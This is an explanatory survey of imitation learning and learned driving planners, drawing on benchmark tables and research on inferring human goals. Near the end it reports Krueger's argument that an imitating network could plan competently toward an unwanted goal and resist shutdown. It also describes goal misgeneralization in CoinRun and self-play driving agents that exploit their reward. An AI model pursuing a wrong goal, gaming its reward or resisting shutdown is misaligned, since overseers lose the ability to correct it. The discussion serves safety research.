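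Continuous actions cause another difficulty, because a clone can match an expert's choice between left and right but will almost never match a steering angle exactly. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) raises this objection to applying Foster and colleagues' result to robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a clone's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. At a growth rate of 10% per step, an error of one millimetre reaches almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

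Their proof applies to clones whose actions change smoothly with the situation and contain at most a simple kind of randomness. Popular methods in robotics avoid the problem by predicting several actions at once or by drawing actions from a more complicated learned distribution. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help. But if disturbances grow by themselves, no method that learns only from recorded runs can rule out exponential growth. These results describe worst cases, and the clone of the walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiment showed no such growth, although the robot also had continuous actions.

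### Forecasting a driver and driving

Researchers have large records of human driving, so they can test a clone both as a predictor and as a replacement. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, did this in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real traffic. The forecasting score compares the path a planner proposes for the next eight seconds with the path the human driver took. For the driving score, the planner controls the car for 15 seconds and loses points for collisions, leaving the road or making no progress. Both scores run from 0 to 100:

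| Planner | Method | Forecasting | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Small network that extends the car's motion along its route | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Larger network trained on human driving | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Image network trained on human driving | 64 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Hand-written formula for speed and distance | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written comparison of 15 options | 42 | 92 |

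PDM-Open was the best forecaster and one of the worst drivers. Dauner and colleagues show a case in which it extrapolates its own small errors until the car leaves the road, which is the accumulation that Ross and Bagnell described. The Intelligent Driver Model, which is more than twenty years old, sets the car's acceleration to

a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

where v is the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car ahead, s\* a safety margin, and a and δ are constants. With a = 1, δ = 4, a target of 15 metres per second and a margin of 20 metres, a car moving at 10 metres per second accelerates at 0.55 m/s² if the gap is 40 metres. If the gap is 20 metres, it slows down at 0.20 m/s².

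PDM-Closed adds planning to this formula. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates each combination for four seconds, scores the results and follows the best one. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard instead.

An early version of PDM-Hybrid, which combines a neural network with a hand-written planner, won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. The network adjusted only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller does not use. It therefore raised the forecasting score to 84, while the hand-written planner controlled the driving. When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the whole path, the driving score fell from 92 to 58.

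The comparison favoured PDM-Closed in some ways. It scored its options with a function much like the benchmark's own, and it received a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users. But it couldn't change lanes.

### Learned driving planners in 2026

Networks that learn from human driving have since become much better drivers. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, list driving scores for the same ordinary nuPlan scenarios and for interPlan, a set of 80 unusual ones with hazards such as crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians:

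| Planner | Method | Ordinary scenarios | Unusual scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDrive | Learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| FlowDrive\* | Learned, with added post-processing | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Gigaflow | Learned by trial and reward in self-play | 93.8 | Not given |
| Mosaic | FlowDrive\* and PDM-Closed combined | 94.2 | 54.1 |

At every step, Mosaic takes a proposal from each of its two planners, rejects any predicted to cause a collision within two seconds, and follows the better of those left. Without the collision check, collisions that were the car's fault rose from 16 to 40 in 1,118 scenarios. In the interPlan scenarios with crashed cars, Mosaic scored 29.8, while each planner alone scored zero.

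Gigaflow learned to drive without any human driving data. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, describes another planner trained by trial and reward, with 5.7 million weights. Its training used records of human driving only to set up the traffic and destinations. The planner averaged 93.0 over three sets of nuPlan scenarios, and on each set it scored higher than a replay of the human driver's path. Adding a short search raised the average to 93.6. The search samples a few alternatives to the network's top-ranked action, simulates each for a few steps, and switches only if one is clearly better.

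A network without a built-in search can drive about as well as a good hand-written planner in this simulator. But Gigaflow and the Xiaomi planner reached that level by practising, and FlowDrive, which learned from recorded driving, scored almost seven points below PDM-Closed.

Real cars don't receive exact positions, which could hurt hand-written planners more than learned ones. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested this with UniAD, a network that detects road users in camera images and then plans a path. Look kept UniAD's perception, replaced its planner with each of 16 textbook planners, and ran them through 436 photorealistic scenarios. Nine of the 16 scored higher than UniAD's own planner. The best scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner, and finished the route in 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car. However,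 the best textbook planner had no advantage against cars that steered straight at it. A newer learned system, WA-JEPA, also scored higher, at 44.9.

Here too, more accurate forecasting did not mean better driving. The textbook planner whose paths were closest to the human driver's had an average error of 0.74 metres and scored 34.9 for driving. The planner that drove best had an average error of 0.87 metres.

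Designers can also keep a learned planner and correct its output. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a hand-written layer that adjusts the proposed path and controls the brakes. On 220 simulated routes, the driving score rose from 42.3 to 55.9 and collisions fell from 117 to 97.

### Taxi routes and detours

The interPlan scores fell by more than half for both FlowDrive and PDM-Closed, so hand-written rules don't guarantee good driving in changed circumstances either. A navigation program with a correct map should cope with a closed street by working out a new route from wherever it is. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained on routes can do the same.

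Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for journeys between intersections in Manhattan, based on taxi data. Given the start and the destination, the network learned to predict the turns. On new journeys, almost every turn it proposed was legal, and almost every route reached the destination. The researchers then forced detours by replacing 1% of the network's chosen turns with other legal ones, and the share of successful journeys fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

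Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the network's routes. It contained streets that don't exist, some running over others in physically impossible ways. As in their later experiment with planetary orbits, the network predicted accurately without a correct model of the underlying system.

A network trained on random journeys handled detours much better than one trained on the shortest routes, probably because random journeys pass through many places that an efficient driver would never visit. Widely spread demonstrations help a robot trained by behavioural cloning in the same way. For predicting people, this means that records of competent planners are a poor source of information about how to recover from mistakes.

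### What broad competence requires

A theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues seems to support the opposite view. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), they proved that any agent good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a transition model, and that researchers can recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

The proof works by giving the agent revealing goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability P. The agent has to choose in advance between two goals for ten presses: that the door opens at most three times, or that it opens more than three times. A competent agent picks the likelier one. Repeating the question with other numbers shows where its choice switches, which is close to 10P. Longer goals give a finer estimate. If the goals have up to n parts, and the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times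 the best possible, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for n = 11 and 0.07 for n = 101.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can observe them fully, and the rules never change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, so it can always return to the button. The agent must also succeed on *every* goal up to the given length. Richens and colleagues show that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate goals, since their choices need not reveal any transition probabilities.

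The taxi network is consistent with the theorem because it lacked the broad competence that the theorem assumes. It could reach destinations by the usual routes but often failed after a detour. The theorem also implies that an agent with a badly wrong map must fail at some goals, and forced detours are a good way to find those goals.

Applied to the exchange between Dewey and Taylor, the theorem supports the idea that a system able to replace planners across many tasks has to learn a transition model, meaning how actions lead to outcomes. A designer doesn't have to build this model in. The theorem doesn't show that the system plans with the model, because an enormous table listing the best action for every goal would pass the same test. It also doesn't cover a system that only predicts people, who pursue a limited range of goals and often fail to achieve them.

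### One action, opposite goals

Even a correct transition model doesn't tell a predictor what a person wants. Suppose someone comes to a fork where the left road leads to the beach and the right one to the office, and she turns left. Several explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Beach is worth 1, office 0 | Takes the road with the highest value | Left |
| Beach is worth −1, office 0 | Takes the road with the lowest value | Left |
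| Both are worth 0 | Follows a fixed rule | Left |

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann generalised this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), showing that any behaviour fits any goal if the observer can choose any account of how the person plans. More observations don't separate the first two rows, because reversing both the goal and the way of choosing leaves the person's action in every situation unchanged. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help much either, since the reversal only adds two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs an assumption that behaviour alone can't supply, such as that people usually choose what they want.

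All the explanations in the table predict the same action, so an imitation learner can copy the woman without deciding between them. A system that infers her goal and then pursues it more effectively than she does has to choose one, because her goal is to get to the beach under the first explanation and to the office under the second. Christiano's narrow value learner, which takes the action a user would prefer, is one such system.

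### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn how people plan instead of assuming it. They represented the person's planning with a value iteration network, so training could adjust the planning procedure to fit the person's biases. They used two kinds of extra information to reduce the ambiguity between biases and goals. One version of the system first learned the planning procedure from tasks where it knew the goal. The other started from a nearly optimal planner and adjusted the planner and the goal together.

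The demonstrators were simulated, with biases such as giving too little weight to the future or overestimating their chances of success. Learning the planner gave better estimates of the goal than assuming the wrong bias. But this gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a value iteration network, which only approximates one. Shah and colleagues suggested combining learning with what psychologists know about human biases.

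Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2024 that a very small mistake in the assumed way of planning can cause a very large error in the inferred goal. Joey Hong and colleagues had found in 2022 that this can happen in the worst case, but that the error stays in proportion to the mistake under some further assumptions.

Another response is to predict what people will do without inferring their goals. ROTE, the method that describes behaviour as short programs, takes this approach. Jha and colleagues found that it predicted people's moves about as accurately as other people did, but it doesn't solve the problem of working out what someone wants.

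### A skilled planner with the wrong goal

Taylor worried about a predictor that plans well but is mediocre at identifying goals. This is a different problem from the reversed goals in the table, because here two goals call for the same actions in the training data and for different actions later. David Krueger, an AI researcher, made a similar argument about imitation in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*:

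1. A flexible network trained to imitate human decisions should learn something close to the process that produces them, which involves planning.
2. It will probably not learn exactly the right process.
3. It might therefore plan towards something that people don't want, and do so competently.

In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited distance ahead, but the network learns the person's way of planning without the limit. If the person looks ten steps ahead, the two make the same choices whenever nothing after the tenth step affects which choice is best, so data from those situations doesn't show which kind of planning the network learned. A planner with no limit may have reasons to gather resources or resist shutdown that the person never had.

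Krueger was uncertain how much this matters. He noted that a person may have information that the network lacks, in which case the network might learn something very different from the person's planning. The mistakes might also be harmless. Designers could restrict the network to make planning less likely, but a network that can't plan may also predict planners badly.

Dewey, replying to Taylor, treats such a plan as an inaccuracy like any other. This is correct in one sense, since a perfect predictor would never output a plan that the person wouldn't make. But rare errors barely change average accuracy. Suppose a predictor plans towards the wrong goal in one decision out of 10,000, and in that decision gives the person's actual choice a probability of 1%. This adds about 0.0005 to its average log-loss, whereas the best network for 4-in-a-row had a log-loss of 1.87. Removing the error would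 barely lower the loss, so training may not remove it, and a test of average accuracy won't find it.

According to the formula of Foster and colleagues, a clone's expected loss is at most the chance that it departs from the expert multiplied by R, the most that is at stake in a run. Where R is small, Dewey is right that reducing the error rate is enough. But if a single bad plan could lose a million units, an error rate of one in 10,000 still allows an expected loss of 100. Taylor's objection matters here because a competent plan for the wrong goal might do that much damage, which a clumsy mistake rarely will.

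The evidence supports parts of Krueger's argument. Leela's network learned some look-ahead by imitating a planner, which fits the first step. Other experiments show that networks can pursue a wrong goal skilfully. Lauro Langosco, Krueger and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the networks still avoided the obstacles and ran to the far right, often passing the coin.

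Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind reported another experiment the same year. A network had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and practised alongside an expert, which it learned to follow. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the network kept following and received penalties.

These networks learned from rewards, so they show that the failure is possible, but not how often prediction alone produces it. Driving research allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of training. The errors of networks trained to imitate drivers look mostly clumsy. Look's summary of earlier research lists copying the driver's previous action and relying too much on the car's current motion, and PDM-Open drifted off the road. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), by contrast, describes networks trained by trial and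 reward. They turned from the correct lane and crossed intersections without collisions, but ignored stop signs and exploited the reward at traffic lights. Their behavior is closer to Taylor's description of a capable system with a slightly wrong goal.

More varied training data can help. In CoinRun, the networks missed the coin much less often when it was away from the end of the level in even a few percent of the training levels. To add such levels, though, the designers had to know that the networks might confuse the coin with the end of the level.
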